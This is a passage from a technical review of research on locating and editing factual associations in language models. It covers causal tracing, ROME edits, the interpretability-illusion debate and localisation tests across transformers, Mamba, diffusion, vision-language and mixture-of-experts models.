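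Makelov and colleagues argue that the conditions for this are common in real MLPs. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so its output matrix discards at least 2,304 dimensions. Suppose one component writes information to the residual stream and a later one reads it. Every MLP in between receives that information, so its hidden values usually vary with the information, partly in directions that the output matrix discards. The output matrix can also write in almost any direction, including the one that the later component reads. Both conditions are therefore met even if the MLP has nothing to do with the task.

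They tested this on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had found that the layer-8 MLP contributed little, but they trained a direction in its hidden values to control which of the two names the model favours. On new names and sentences, patching that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. After they deleted the part of the direction that the output matrix discards, the patch removed only 13.5%. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference.

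They also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added its effect to the real MLP's output. The effect was even stronger. Random weights can't have learned anything about names, so the patch must have relied on the MLP's position between the components that do the task.

### From patches to edited facts

The published version of the study, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), applies the same test to 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, across eight relations. For a pair such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the researchers patched the MLP's hidden values at the last subject token, using a direction trained to change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". These patches had a strong effect, but it practically vanished when the researchers kept only the connected part of the direction or replaced the whole MLP activation.

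The differences between the two subjects' activations aligned closely with the discarded part of the trained direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect alignment) and less with the connected part (about 0.4). As in the toy network, the information that distinguishes the two landmarks lies mostly in directions that don't affect the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues also prove that every such patch has a matching rank-one edit. Let W be the MLP's output matrix, and let u_A and u_B be the hidden values for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The patch changes the MLP's output by

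((u_B − u_A) · v) Wv

A rank-one edit replaces W with W + abᵀ, which changes the output for input u_A by (b · u_A) a. If a equals the patch's change to the output and b · u_A = 1, the edit and the patch change that output identically. Of the vectors b that meet this condition, one disturbs other outputs the least, by the same criterion that ROME uses. Unlike the patch, the edit acts on every token in every prompt, but tests showed that this made a negligible difference to the results.

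If patching activations at some layer can change a fact through a dormant pathway, one the model does not normally use, then a weight edit at that layer can change it too, even if the fact was not stored there. Makelov and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why ROME works at so many layers.

They also worked in reverse, starting from real ROME edits and looking for the most similar intervention along a single direction. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the match was close. Without the discarded part of the direction, the matching intervention's rewrite score fell below 0.001 in every case. Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 by default, which is just outside that range, so this half of the argument is weaker for the best-known edits. They judged the match by the new answer's probability and the overall disturbance to the MLP's output, and did not test related facts.

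An edit that uses a dormant route can still be good, because editing is meant to change the model and a new route to "Rome" does that. According to Makelov and colleagues, the illusion is concluding from ROME's success that the edited layer stored the fact.

### Is "illusion" the right word?

Some of the researchers who developed the method of training directions objected. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) interpret the results as discoveries about how networks represent information. Geiger also co-wrote the 2024 version of the study they criticise.

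They describe the toy network as computing x − x + x. The direction v and its mirror image, (1, −1, 0)/√2, each carry a copy of the input, and their contributions to the output, x and −x, cancel. Patching v replaces only one copy, giving 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this view, the network does contain the information along v, and the patch reveals it.

Makelov and colleagues accept that both descriptions are mathematically possible, but they think cancelling copies are the less likely account of a real MLP, partly because their method also finds such directions in random weights. It would also be odd if every MLP between two communicating components contained strong signals that happened to cancel.

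Wu and colleagues also show that the test for an illusion can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, the input affects the output only through h₃, yet the test counts most of the h₃ direction as discarded by the output weights. Patching only the connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The same procedure gives 2.6 for the misleading direction v, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order. Rescaling the connected parts to length 1 gives 5 for both, so the test still cannot identify the genuine direction.

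The toy network is unusually hard for the test because it has only one output, so every connected part points the same way. Real output matrices have hundreds of outputs. In GPT-2 small, the test did separate the suspicious direction in the layer-8 MLP from one that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

The two sides also disagree about how to measure success on the indirect-object task. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share this kind of work, so a patch to one of them matters if it removes nearly half of the model's preference for the correct name, even if it rarely reverses the answer. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the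 order of the names. The disagreement is mostly about what to call the patch's effect, since neither side thinks the model normally uses that MLP for the task.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual experiment is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return the other prompt's answer, and probably wouldn't work for any other fact. Wu and colleagues would want each direction trained on many examples and tested on new ones.

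This is a good reason not to treat the trained direction as the model's own representation of location. It weakens the argument about editing less, because ROME also optimises for one fact at a time. If a search aimed at a single fact is flexible enough to produce the desired answer almost anywhere, getting that answer is only weak evidence of what was there before the search.

### What a genuine success looks like

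Makelov and colleagues also give a positive example from the same task and model. They trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 instead of inside the MLP. Everything earlier layers added at that token passes through this point, so a signal can't bypass the patch as it can bypass an MLP.

Patching this direction reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong one. Patching only the part that the three main name-mover heads can read reduced it by 127.5%, and replacing the entire residual stream reduced it by 123.6%. The corresponding figures for the MLP had been 46.7%, 13.5% and −8%.

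They then checked where the signal came from and where it went. The S-inhibition heads, which earlier work had identified as its source, wrote to the direction differently depending on which name came first. The name-mover heads' attention was most sensitive to a similar direction (cosine similarity 0.78, against about 0.03 for random vectors). The direction they had found also had an interpretable role in ordinary web text.

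Making a comparable case for the Space Needle would require identifying which components write "Seattle" to the residual stream in the unedited model and which read it, then showing that the edit changes that same signal. ROME can work without changing such a signal, because it changes the MLP's output to the wanted one even if the original output never contained "Seattle".

### Does the old fact survive?

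An edit that replaced the stored fact should make the new answer appear wherever the model used to rely on the old one, but edits often fail to do this. After a ROME edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model puts the tower in Rome as long as the prompt names the tower. If the prompt names Rome instead and the model has to supply the landmark, it writes about the Colosseum. A prompt that names Paris can still lead it to mention the Eiffel Tower.

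These reversed prompts are weaker evidence than they seem. Meng and colleagues had already pointed out that the two directions behave as separate associations. If the model stores "Eiffel Tower → Paris" separately from "Paris → Eiffel Tower", an edit could fully replace the first and leave the second unchanged. The test shows that the edit changes less than what a person would call the fact, but it doesn't show where either association is stored.

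Prompts that describe the subject without naming it are more revealing because they still ask the question in the same direction, from subject to attribute. One edit makes the model give English instead of French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. When the prompt identifies her only by a film she appeared in, the edited model still answers French. The model can therefore produce the old answer without using the edited association. This doesn't necessarily mean that it stores a second copy of the fact, since the film itself may suggest a French-speaking cast.

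Edits can also fail to carry over to synonyms and can change predictions for other words. After an edit to what cheese is made from, the model's answer for "fromage" stays the same, whereas a person who learned something new about cheese would apply it to fromage too. The edit also shifts the predictions for several other cheeses. Both effects fit the way ROME works, since subjects with overlapping keys don't always have related meanings.

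An edited answer can also appear in response to a different question. After an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, a model given the text "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" may continue with "Rome". The edit seems to push the model towards "Rome" whenever the Louvre has been mentioned, regardless of the question. Unedited facts can leak too. For example, one attention head promotes "basketball" when a prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Edited and original facts may therefore differ only in degree.

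Another test is whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy and cannot be reached by the Paris metro. Makelov and colleagues report that editing a single fact often fails to have the expected effect on such implied facts. They cite two 2023 benchmarks, one by Cohen and colleagues on the "ripple effects" of edits and one by Zhong and colleagues that uses multi-step questions.

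If the model normally works out the tower's country from its city, completely replacing the city should change the country too. But if it learned the country separately, it can still give the old country after a perfect edit to the city. A related answer that doesn't change is therefore evidence of an incomplete edit only when there is some reason to think the model derives it from the edited fact.

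### An edited birthplace

A model's behaviour shows only the end of its computation, so in *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz and colleagues also looked at how an edited answer develops inside GPT-2 XL. They used ROME at layer 17 to change the model's answer for Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. At each layer, they used the residual stream to rank the possible next words, as Geva and colleagues had done for "Iron Man".

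In the unedited model, "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", is the first sign of South Africa and enters the top ten at layer 39. "South" becomes the top word at layer 42. In the edited model, "Germany" is already the top word at layer 24.

Benz and colleagues report that the new answer emerges 15 layers earlier than the old one, at layer 24 rather than layer 39. The gap is 18 layers if it is measured between the layers where each answer first ranks top. They argue that if the edit had updated the model's own knowledge of the birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at a similar depth to the old one. Editing at layer 7, the layer that causal tracing would have indicated, gave qualitatively similar results.

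The gap suggests that the model handles the injected answer differently, but doesn't establish that it takes a different route. ROME trains its new value to make the chosen answer likely, so "Germany" may have a stronger signal along the usual route and become the top prediction sooner. The two answers also differ in form, because "South" is only the first word of "South Africa" and begins many other names.

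A word can also appear at an early layer because of a cue in the prompt's wording, without any edit. In the unedited model, "Seattle" enters the top ten at layer 2 or 3 for two prompts in which "downtown" comes just before the answer. Benz and colleagues think the model is matching "downtown" with "Seattle". When they moved "downtown" to the beginning of the prompt, "Seattle" no longer appeared early.

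This comparison covers only one edit to one fact, and it needs a control. An experimenter could use ROME to install "South Africa" again in the unedited model. If the reinstalled answer also rose to the top around layer 24, the early appearance would be a side effect of ROME's strong signal. Repeating the measurement on many facts, including cases where the unedited model already gives Germany as the birthplace, would help separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the word.

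### What edit success does establish

A successful ROME edit shows two things. The hidden values of the edited layer's MLP at the last subject token distinguish this subject from most others, since otherwise the edit would also change the answers for those subjects. Later components can also carry the MLP's new output to the end of the prompt and turn it into the new answer.

A layer can meet both conditions without having supplied the old answer. Once the model has identified the Space Needle, that information can remain available at the "le" token for many layers. An edit at any of those layers has a chance of working, as long as attention still has to read from that token. This would explain why ROME succeeds at many layers even if the fact isn't stored in each of them.

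It also suggests why edits at GPT-J's last layer fail. No attention layer follows the last MLP, so what that MLP writes at "le" can't reach the final token. Because the failure follows from the structure of the network, it isn't evidence against storage at that layer, just as a successful edit at another layer isn't evidence that the fact was stored there.

A successful edit establishes only the weakest form of editable localisation, which is that a small change in this region is enough to change the model's answer. To favour this region over others, the experimenter would have to compare the edit with well-optimised edits elsewhere. To claim that the region held the original fact, they would also need evidence from the model before the edit, because the edit can create an association that was not stored there before.

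## Do the findings hold in other kinds of model?

Researchers have found the early site in models other than GPT-2 XL, including newer transformers, a model that has neither attention nor MLPs, and models that read in both directions. The module responsible for it varies between models, though, and some vision-language models lack an early site.

A similar map in another model shows that the measurement generalises, but not that the model stores facts at the bright cells, because the other explanations for those cells carry over too. If noise exaggerates the MLP peak in one transformer, it may well do so in others. The two claims are easy to confuse. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), for example, introduces causal tracing as a way to identify where a network stores facts, then describes the result as the parts of the representation that are sufficient to retrieve the answer.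 Repeating the procedure in more models supports only the second description.

### Attention or MLPs?

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of transformers, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* For each of 17 models, they took 100 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly and ran causal tracing with the usual noise on the subject. In the GPT and Llama models, early MLPs had strong effects at the last subject token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, early attention layers stood out instead. In the other Qwen-based models, both MLPs and attention contributed.

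Choe and colleagues got a different ranking when they severed either attention or the MLPs in the layers where the tracing effect was most concentrated and measured how much of the effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

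By this test, all four models depend mainly on MLPs. Choe and colleagues think severing understates the role of attention, because information can travel around a blocked attention layer. The set-up may also understate it, because only one state at the last subject token is clean in a severing run, while the rest of the name is still garbled. Attention at "le" would therefore collect garbled information about "Space" and "Need" whether or not the experimenter froze it. Restoring a clean attention output supplies what attention collected from the intact name, so both results could be right.

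Choe and colleagues set module outputs at the last subject token to zero, five layers at a time. They then counted subject-related words among the 50 top-ranked tokens, as Geva and colleagues had done, but also accepted words with similar meanings. The count dropped sharply after zeroing early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, and after zeroing early attention in the two Qwen-based models. They conclude that Qwen models store a substantial share of facts in early attention.

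The drop could also mean that early attention assembles the name from its pieces, in which case blocking it would stop the model from identifying the subject. Choe and colleagues partly addressed this by tracing 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. Early attention remained important in the Qwen-based models, even though these names had no pieces to assemble. But for these prompts they report results only from restoring modules, not from blocking them.

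The division between families isn't clear-cut either. GPT-2 Large showed early attention effects. Restoring attention in Llama-3.2-3B showed no such effects, but blocking it caused a clear drop. Choe and colleagues found that none of the differences they compared explained the pattern, including MLP size, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary. The DeepSeek models mostly resembled the Qwen or Llama models they were built on, so the difference seems to persist through further training.

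Choe and colleagues suggest that edits to Qwen models should target attention more than MLPs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* gives a reason to doubt this. Causal tracing of Qwen2.5-7B in that paper also showed an early attention effect, but it was secondary to that of the MLPs. Batch edits to the MLPs in four of the model's layers then succeeded on all 500 test facts. Even if attention does part of the recall in Qwen, editing the MLPs can evidently override it.

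Multilingual models also vary in which modules matter. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found the early MLP site in EuroLLM and in mT5, which has separate networks for processing the input and generating the output. In mT5, the early site spanned every layer of the input network, and the first subject token mattered almost as much as the last. At the late site, both MLPs and attention mattered. Lu and colleagues studied models that route each token to a few experts. They could attribute a layer's effect to one expert in Qwen3-30B, but in Mixtral only to all the active experts together.

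### A model without MLPs

Mamba, a recurrent language model, carries information from earlier tokens forward in a running state. Each layer has a state-space path, which brings in that earlier information, and a gate, which scales that path's output. An output matrix then writes the result to the residual stream.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced 400 facts through Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They swapped the subject instead of adding noise, for example by replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé. Restoring hidden states in Mamba revealed the same two sites as in earlier work, one at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers and one at the final token in the late layers.

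In Pythia, MLP outputs had an effect at the early site but not at the late one. No part of Mamba showed this pattern strongly. The output of the state-space path had a strong effect only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer. The gate had more effect at the early site than at the late one, but its effect was very weak. The output of the whole layer had strong effects at both sites. When Sharma and colleagues cut each path in turn, the output matrix mattered most at both sites.

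The corrupted prompts were ordinary sentences, so noise can't have created the early site in this experiment. An early site also can't by itself show that MLPs store facts, since Mamba has no MLPs. For GPT-2 XL, the evidence that MLPs store facts has to come from the comparison of modules, and that result did not carry over to Mamba.

Editing carried over more easily. ROME needs only a matrix that it can treat as a memory, and Sharma and colleagues got good results with each of three matrices in Mamba over a range of early and middle layers. The output matrix worked best. Edits to the matrix that feeds the state-space path also worked in many layers, even though restoring that path's output had no strong effect at the early site. The severing test had shown that the path matters there, so restoration and severing give conflicting results for it, as they do for attention in Qwen.

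Sharma and colleagues also blocked the state-space path for selected tokens, ten layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 50% in the early-to-middle layers. Blocking the subject lowered it in the earliest layers and again at layers 43 to 48. Geva and colleagues found a similar order in transformers, with the relation first and the subject second. However, the intervention cut each blocked token off from all later tokens, so it can't show what information the final token itself takes in.

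Sharma and colleagues speculate that such different networks produce similar maps because they process text from left to right. A model that does this can recognise "The Space Needle" only when it reaches the end of the name, which is also when recognising it first becomes useful.

### Models that read in both directions

Masked diffusion models offer a way to test that idea. They write by starting with a row of masks and replacing a few at a time with tokens. They learn to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides, so they can use the whole of a name when processing each of its tokens.

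*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares two masked diffusion models with left-to-right models of similar size and depth. It pairs LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights were used to initialise Dream. The researchers used the standard noise and restored modules in windows of ten layers. For the diffusion models, they put eight masks after the prompt and read the answer's probability at the first mask, in a single pass. They used the fractional measure, which puts models that differ in confidence on the same scale.

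All four maps had an early site at the last subject token, mainly from MLPs, and a late site at the answer's position, mainly from attention. LLaDA is the more important of the two diffusion models here because Dream could have inherited its early site from Qwen, whereas LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch to read in both directions. Reading from left to right therefore can't be the only reason the last subject token stands out.

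It may still help to explain how much that token stands out. The table shows the peak recovery at the early site for facts that the models predicted with similar confidence.

| Clean probability of the answer | Llama | LLaDA | Qwen | Dream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1–0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 76% | 19% | 66% | 41% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

In all nine confidence bands, the diffusion model had a lower peak than the model it was paired with. The researchers conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. One would also expect a lower peak if the answer's position could get the same information from several tokens of the name, because restoring only one of them would then recover less.

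They traced three more pairs of models, and in five of the six models the effect again peaked at the last subject token. The exception was DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model adapted from GPT-2 medium, where it peaked at the first. But edits to DiffuGPT-m worked better at the last subject token (91%) than at the first (62%). Until this result, average maps had looked like a fairly good guide to which token to edit, though not to which layer.

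For LLaDA and Dream, the researchers also ranked layers in two ways that involve neither noise nor restoration:

- Gradient attribution multiplies each MLP output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. This estimates how much the output contributes to the answer, without changing anything in the run.
- MLP knockout sets the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero, ten layers at a time, in an otherwise clean run.

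In LLaDA, the correlation with tracing was 0.90 for attribution and 0.95 for knockout, close to the 0.98 that both reached in Dream. Attribution also picked out the last subject token. This is the best evidence from any of these models that the early site isn't a product of noise, and the knockout adds some evidence that the site is necessary.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because neighbouring ten-layer windows share nine layers. This overlap smooths every curve, and two smooth curves that both decline after the early layers will rank the windows in much the same order. The agreement also doesn't establish whether the MLPs store facts, because the MLPs that the knockout removed may only have been identifying the subject.

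### When the subject is a picture

A vision-language model converts an image into extra tokens and passes them to a language model along with the question. Tracing needs some adaptation for these models. LLaVA, a widely used family of them, represents an image as 576 tokens, and *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding noise to all of them did so much damage that hardly any effects could be recovered. The researchers instead left the image unchanged and changed the words that refer to it. For a picture of the Space Needle, they turned "Which city is this building located in?" into a question about the Taj Mahal.

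With this corruption, the MLPs with the strongest effects in LLaVA-7B were in layers 1 to 4. In a text model with the same backbone, they were in layers 4 to 7. Basu and colleagues conclude that LLaVA retrieves facts from earlier layers. But their corrupted run leaves the picture intact and removes the instruction to use it. Restoring early states at "this building" could bring back that instruction without any information about Seattle.

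Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) put the noise on the image tokens in *Too Late to Recall* and got almost the opposite result. Using attribution patching, they found a middle-to-late site at the final tokens in three LLaVA models, but no early site at the image. The text models that these were built from had both sites. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had much more training on images, also had both sites when the subject appeared only in a picture.

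Venhoff and colleagues argue that LLaVA models recognise the subject too late to use the early MLPs that would recall facts about it. Of 14 vision-language models, 11 answered factual questions about a pictured subject less accurately than a text model given the subject's name. LLaVA-1.5-13B got 28% right and its text model 44%, even though the test included only pictures whose subject the vision-language model had identified correctly. Probes could reliably identify the subject only from the middle-to-late layers of the LLaVA models, but from every layer of Gemma and Qwen.

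To test the explanation, they took 100 questions per LLaVA model that the model got wrong and its text model got right. They ran the text model on the subject's name, saved the early MLP outputs at the name's tokens, and inserted them into the LLaVA model's run. This corrected 35% of the answers on average. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%, and copying LLaVA's own states at the image from later layers into earlier ones corrected 13%.

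This supports early-layer recall by a different method from tracing. The patch gives a model something it never computed, rather than repairing a noised run, and the model then answers correctly. However, the comparison with random positions slightly favours the patched positions, because Venhoff and colleagues chose each one using a score that rewarded movement towards the text model's answer.

The patch also doesn't show whether the inserted MLP outputs contain "Argentina" or only identify the Perito Moreno Glacier in a form that LLaVA's own layers can use. Inserting just the embeddings of the name, without any MLP outputs, would help to distinguish these possibilities. If that corrected as many answers, LLaVA's own layers would be doing the recall. A simpler experiment hints that they can do some of it. When Venhoff and colleagues prompted the models to reason in words before answering,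 LLaVA-1.5-13B's score rose from 28% to 37%, while its text model gained only one point. LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't improve.

### A null result with forced answers

One study found no localised site. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) asked questions about finance, medicine and transport, such as whether a patient on warfarin should take aspirin or acetaminophen for a headache. Marín appended the right answer in one run and a wrong one in another, rather than corrupting the question. Marín then replaced the state entering one layer of the wrong-answer run with the corresponding state from the right-answer run. A score of 1 meant that the right answer's logit had fully recovered, and 0 meant no recovery.

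In LLaMA-2 13B, the average recovery was close to 0 at every depth. Mistral 7B averaged 0.32 on the questions that required specialist rules, but the standard deviation was 0.96 and the recovery did not fall in a consistent band of layers. StableLM-2 1.6B recovered fully at every layer and averaged 1.38 on one type of question. Marín excluded these results as a coding error. The software organises that model's layers differently, so the patch inserted states from the wrong depth. Marín had already left Qwen2 1.5B out of the patching because its tokeniser split some answers into several pieces.

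Marín says the null result could mean that recall is spread across many layers, or that single-layer patching missed a local mechanism. A further problem with the design is that the scores would not depend on where the model recalls the fact. In a left-to-right model, two runs that differ only in their last token have identical states at every earlier token, so patching an earlier token should change nothing and score 0. Patching the last token at any layer, even the first, should reproduce the right-answer run exactly and score 1.

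LLaMA-2's results averaged near 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, which fits neither case. The patch may have been misaligned for LLaMA-2 too, or the runs may have differed in more than one token. The protocol calls for single-token answers, but the sample answers in the dataset are a sentence or more long. Marín has corrected the code but not yet rerun the patching. Even a rerun without these problems couldn't detect an early site at the subject, because the question is the same in both runs, and so is every state computed from it alone.

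## Which controls would show that a localisation result is robust?

The most useful controls would give different results if the model stored the fact somewhere else, or had no single place for it. Most tracing studies can't include such a check, because nobody knows where a pretrained model stores its facts. Marín, for example, had no known case on which to test the patching code. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting information in chosen weights, as Lee and colleagues did to test unlearning, and then checking whether a localisation method finds it.

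### Planted sentences

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted information in known neurons to test localisation methods that score single MLP neurons. Their injection benchmark uses 156 sentences defining things that became well known only in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The four GPT-2 and Pythia models they tested had learned from older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked a small random share of the MLP value vectors across all layers, and trained only those vectors until the model could recite the sentence. Each value vector belongs to one neuron, so they knew which neurons a localisation method should find.

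In one version they trained 0.1% of the vectors and had each method select 0.5% of the neurons in every layer. A random selection would include about 0.5% of the trained neurons. Hard Concrete, the best method overall, found between 68% and 94% of them, depending on the model. It learns a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while still letting the model produce the sentence. Integrated gradients, the technique behind the knowledge-neuron studies, found between 30% and 85%. When the number of neurons selected was only about the number trained, roughly half of Hard Concrete's selections were correct.

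Their deletion benchmark covers text that the models memorised in pretraining, such as poems and mailing addresses. Nobody knows where the models store this text, so Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons each method had selected and measured how well the model could still predict the text. They also measured its accuracy on other memorised texts, since switching off neurons could delete one passage by damaging the whole model. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when they switched off 0.5% of the neurons per layer in Pythia-6.9B.

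| How they chose the neurons | Target text | Other memorised texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming (also learns a mask) | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Size of activation | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| At random | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The methods that erased the most also did the most damage elsewhere. In GPT-2 XL, for example, switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one address made the model worse at other addresses. Either the method selects some neurons that aren't involved in the target address, or the model uses the same neurons for several addresses. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

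In GPT-2 XL, Chang and colleagues also compared switching off neurons across many layers with switching off the same number in one layer. They switched off 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers, which is about 300 neurons, or 4.7% of a single layer. When they used integrated gradients to choose the neurons, switching off 300 across the layers erased more of the target text than switching off 300 in any single layer except the first. Switching off 300 in the first layer also badly affected other texts. This is evidence against single-layer storage of long passages recited word for word, but Chang and colleagues distinguish reciting a passage from knowing a fact.

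Causal tracing wasn't among the five methods, and the injection benchmark would have to change to include it. The planted neurons lie in all layers, and every method gets the same quota per layer, so a method gets no credit for finding the right depth, which is most of what a tracing map is meant to show. A test of tracing would need to plant each fact in a few adjacent layers.

### A model with a built-in memory

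In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) trained small transformers with an explicit memory. The main model runs its state through the same three layers four times. Between passes, it uses a shared memory made of 128 small networks called experts, and a router selects which ones to use. The model learns from about 40,000 artificial facts, each linking an entity and a relation to another entity, and from two-step questions that combine them.

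For each fact tested, one expert got nearly all of the router's weight (0.93 to 0.98 on average, depending on the training run). If that expert holds the fact, suppressing it should make the model lose the fact, and suppressing other experts should not. Over five training runs, suppressing the detected expert cut mean recall to 0.169, ranging from 0.020 to 0.460 between runs. Mean recall was 1.000 after suppressing a wrong expert and 0.988 after suppressing a random one. When Niu suppressed the detected expert only on the first pass, recall stayed between 0.380 and 0.939, because later passes read the same expert again.

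Even in this model, a drop in recall after removing a component doesn't show that the component stores the facts. Zeroing all the experts cut recall to 0.020, and zeroing only the router cut it to 0.013. The router selects experts and has about 0.15% as many parameters as the memory. Its counterpart in a tracing study would be the component that identifies the subject, and a removal test alone would make that component look like the store. The wrong-expert control distinguishes the two, because losing one expert affects the facts assigned to it, while losing the router affects nearly all the facts.

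The size of a drop also doesn't measure how much a component stores. The model still recalled 33% of its facts with the whole memory switched off, so even a model with a dedicated memory keeps some facts elsewhere. But recall was lower, at 16.9%, when only the right expert was missing, possibly because another expert then writes something misleading.

Niu also edited single facts in four types of model, with and without the memory and with and without the repeated passes. The edits could change the direct answer in all four, most easily in the models without a memory, where they succeeded on every fact. The models differed on two-step questions that depended on the edited fact. In models with a memory, 71% to 96% of those answers changed as they should, compared with 4% to 30% in models with only repeated passes and at most 3% in a plain transformer.

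When a model rereads a fact from a known store, a successful edit to that store also changes the answers that depend on the fact. Testing only the direct answer would not have revealed the difference. But the plain transformer may have learned the two-step answers separately, in which case no edit to the single fact could have changed them.

These planted memories are simpler than those of a pretrained model, which makes them easier to localise. Chang and colleagues trained each copy on one sentence in one wording, and only the chosen weights could change. Niu built models whose architecture sends each fact to a particular expert, and makes no claim about pretraining on natural language. Pretraining presents a fact in many wordings among billions of other sentences, and every weight can change. If a method can't find planted facts, we should therefore put little trust in its maps of natural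 ones, though even a method that finds planted facts may fail on natural ones.

### Matched controls in two mixture-of-experts models

When the location is unknown, an experimenter can still compare the chosen site with well-matched alternatives. Lu and colleagues give a good example in their June 2026 study of Qwen3-30B and Mixtral, where they check at each step whether something less specific would have worked as well. They restore a whole layer's expert output at the final token and test whether one expert accounts for the recovery.

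They collected 256 CounterFact facts for each model, used 128 (the discovery facts) to choose a layer and an expert, and kept the other 128 for validation. They needed the second set because the layer that scores best out of several dozen on one sample leads partly by luck. In Qwen3, layer 44 of 48 ranked first on both sets, and on the validation facts it recovered 0.901 in logit difference, against 0.592 for the second-best layer. In Mixtral, layer 19 of 32 ranked first on the discovery facts, but layer 21 was slightly better on the validation facts (0.496 against 0.457). The Mixtral result is therefore better evidence for a band of middle layers than for layer 19 in particular.

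To isolate an expert's contribution, Lu and colleagues took the layer's output and subtracted what it would have been without that expert. They did this in both the clean and the noised run, then added the difference between the two contributions to the noised run. An expert qualified only if it was active for at least 64 of the 128 discovery facts, which ruled out experts that helped a lot but were active for only a few facts.

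| Validation result, in logit difference | Qwen3, expert 69 in layer 44 | Mixtral, expert 6 in layer 19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery from the whole layer | +0.901 | +0.457 |
| Recovery from the chosen expert | +0.463 | +0.099 |
| Advantage over other active experts | +0.400 (0.276 to 0.533) | −0.175 (−0.284 to −0.072) |
| Advantage over one matched active expert | +0.459 | −0.081 |
| The same, with patches of equal size | +0.188 | −0.062 |

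(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The last two rows cover only facts for which the chosen expert was active.)

For Mixtral, the control that changes the conclusion is the comparison with other active experts. The chosen expert had a positive effect, but the other expert that the router picked for the same prompt had a larger one on average. Without this comparison, a researcher might have concluded that the chosen expert was a factual expert.

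In Qwen3, the matched expert was the one whose router weight was closest to expert 69's. The equal-size comparison then scaled both patches to the length of the shorter one, to test whether expert 69 helped only because its patch was larger. Its advantage fell from 0.459 to 0.188, so patch size accounted for more than half of it, but not all.

They also inserted the patch for one fact into the run for another. The average effect was −0.032, compared with +0.463 for the right patch, so expert 69 isn't just repairing the final token in a way that works for any fact. But this control is only limited evidence that the expert stores the fact, because the patch comes from a clean run in which the model may already have worked out the answer by layer 44. An expert that only passed on "Virginia" from an earlier layer would also help with the right fact and not with others.

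For Mixtral, the two experts that the router chose in the clean run together recovered 0.461, about as much as the whole layer. This was inevitable because the layer's output is the sum of its experts' contributions, so Lu and colleagues compared this pair with other pairs. It recovered 0.303 more than a sample of pairs drawn from all eight experts, but this is a weak test because an expert inactive in both runs contributes nothing to a patch. A stricter test used only experts that were active in the clean or the noised run. On the 70 facts where this left any alternative pairs, the original pair still recovered 0.176 more (0.068 to 0.281).

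Facts with the same relation tend to behave alike, so a further test used the average for each relation. Qwen3's expert 69 kept its advantage (p = 0.0012) and Mixtral's expert kept its disadvantage (p = 0.031). Expert 69 recovered 1.387 for places of work and 1.240 for administrative locations, but only 0.018 for genres. For the positions that athletes play, it did worse than other active experts. Each of these groups has only five to seven facts, but the expert seems to matter mainly for places.

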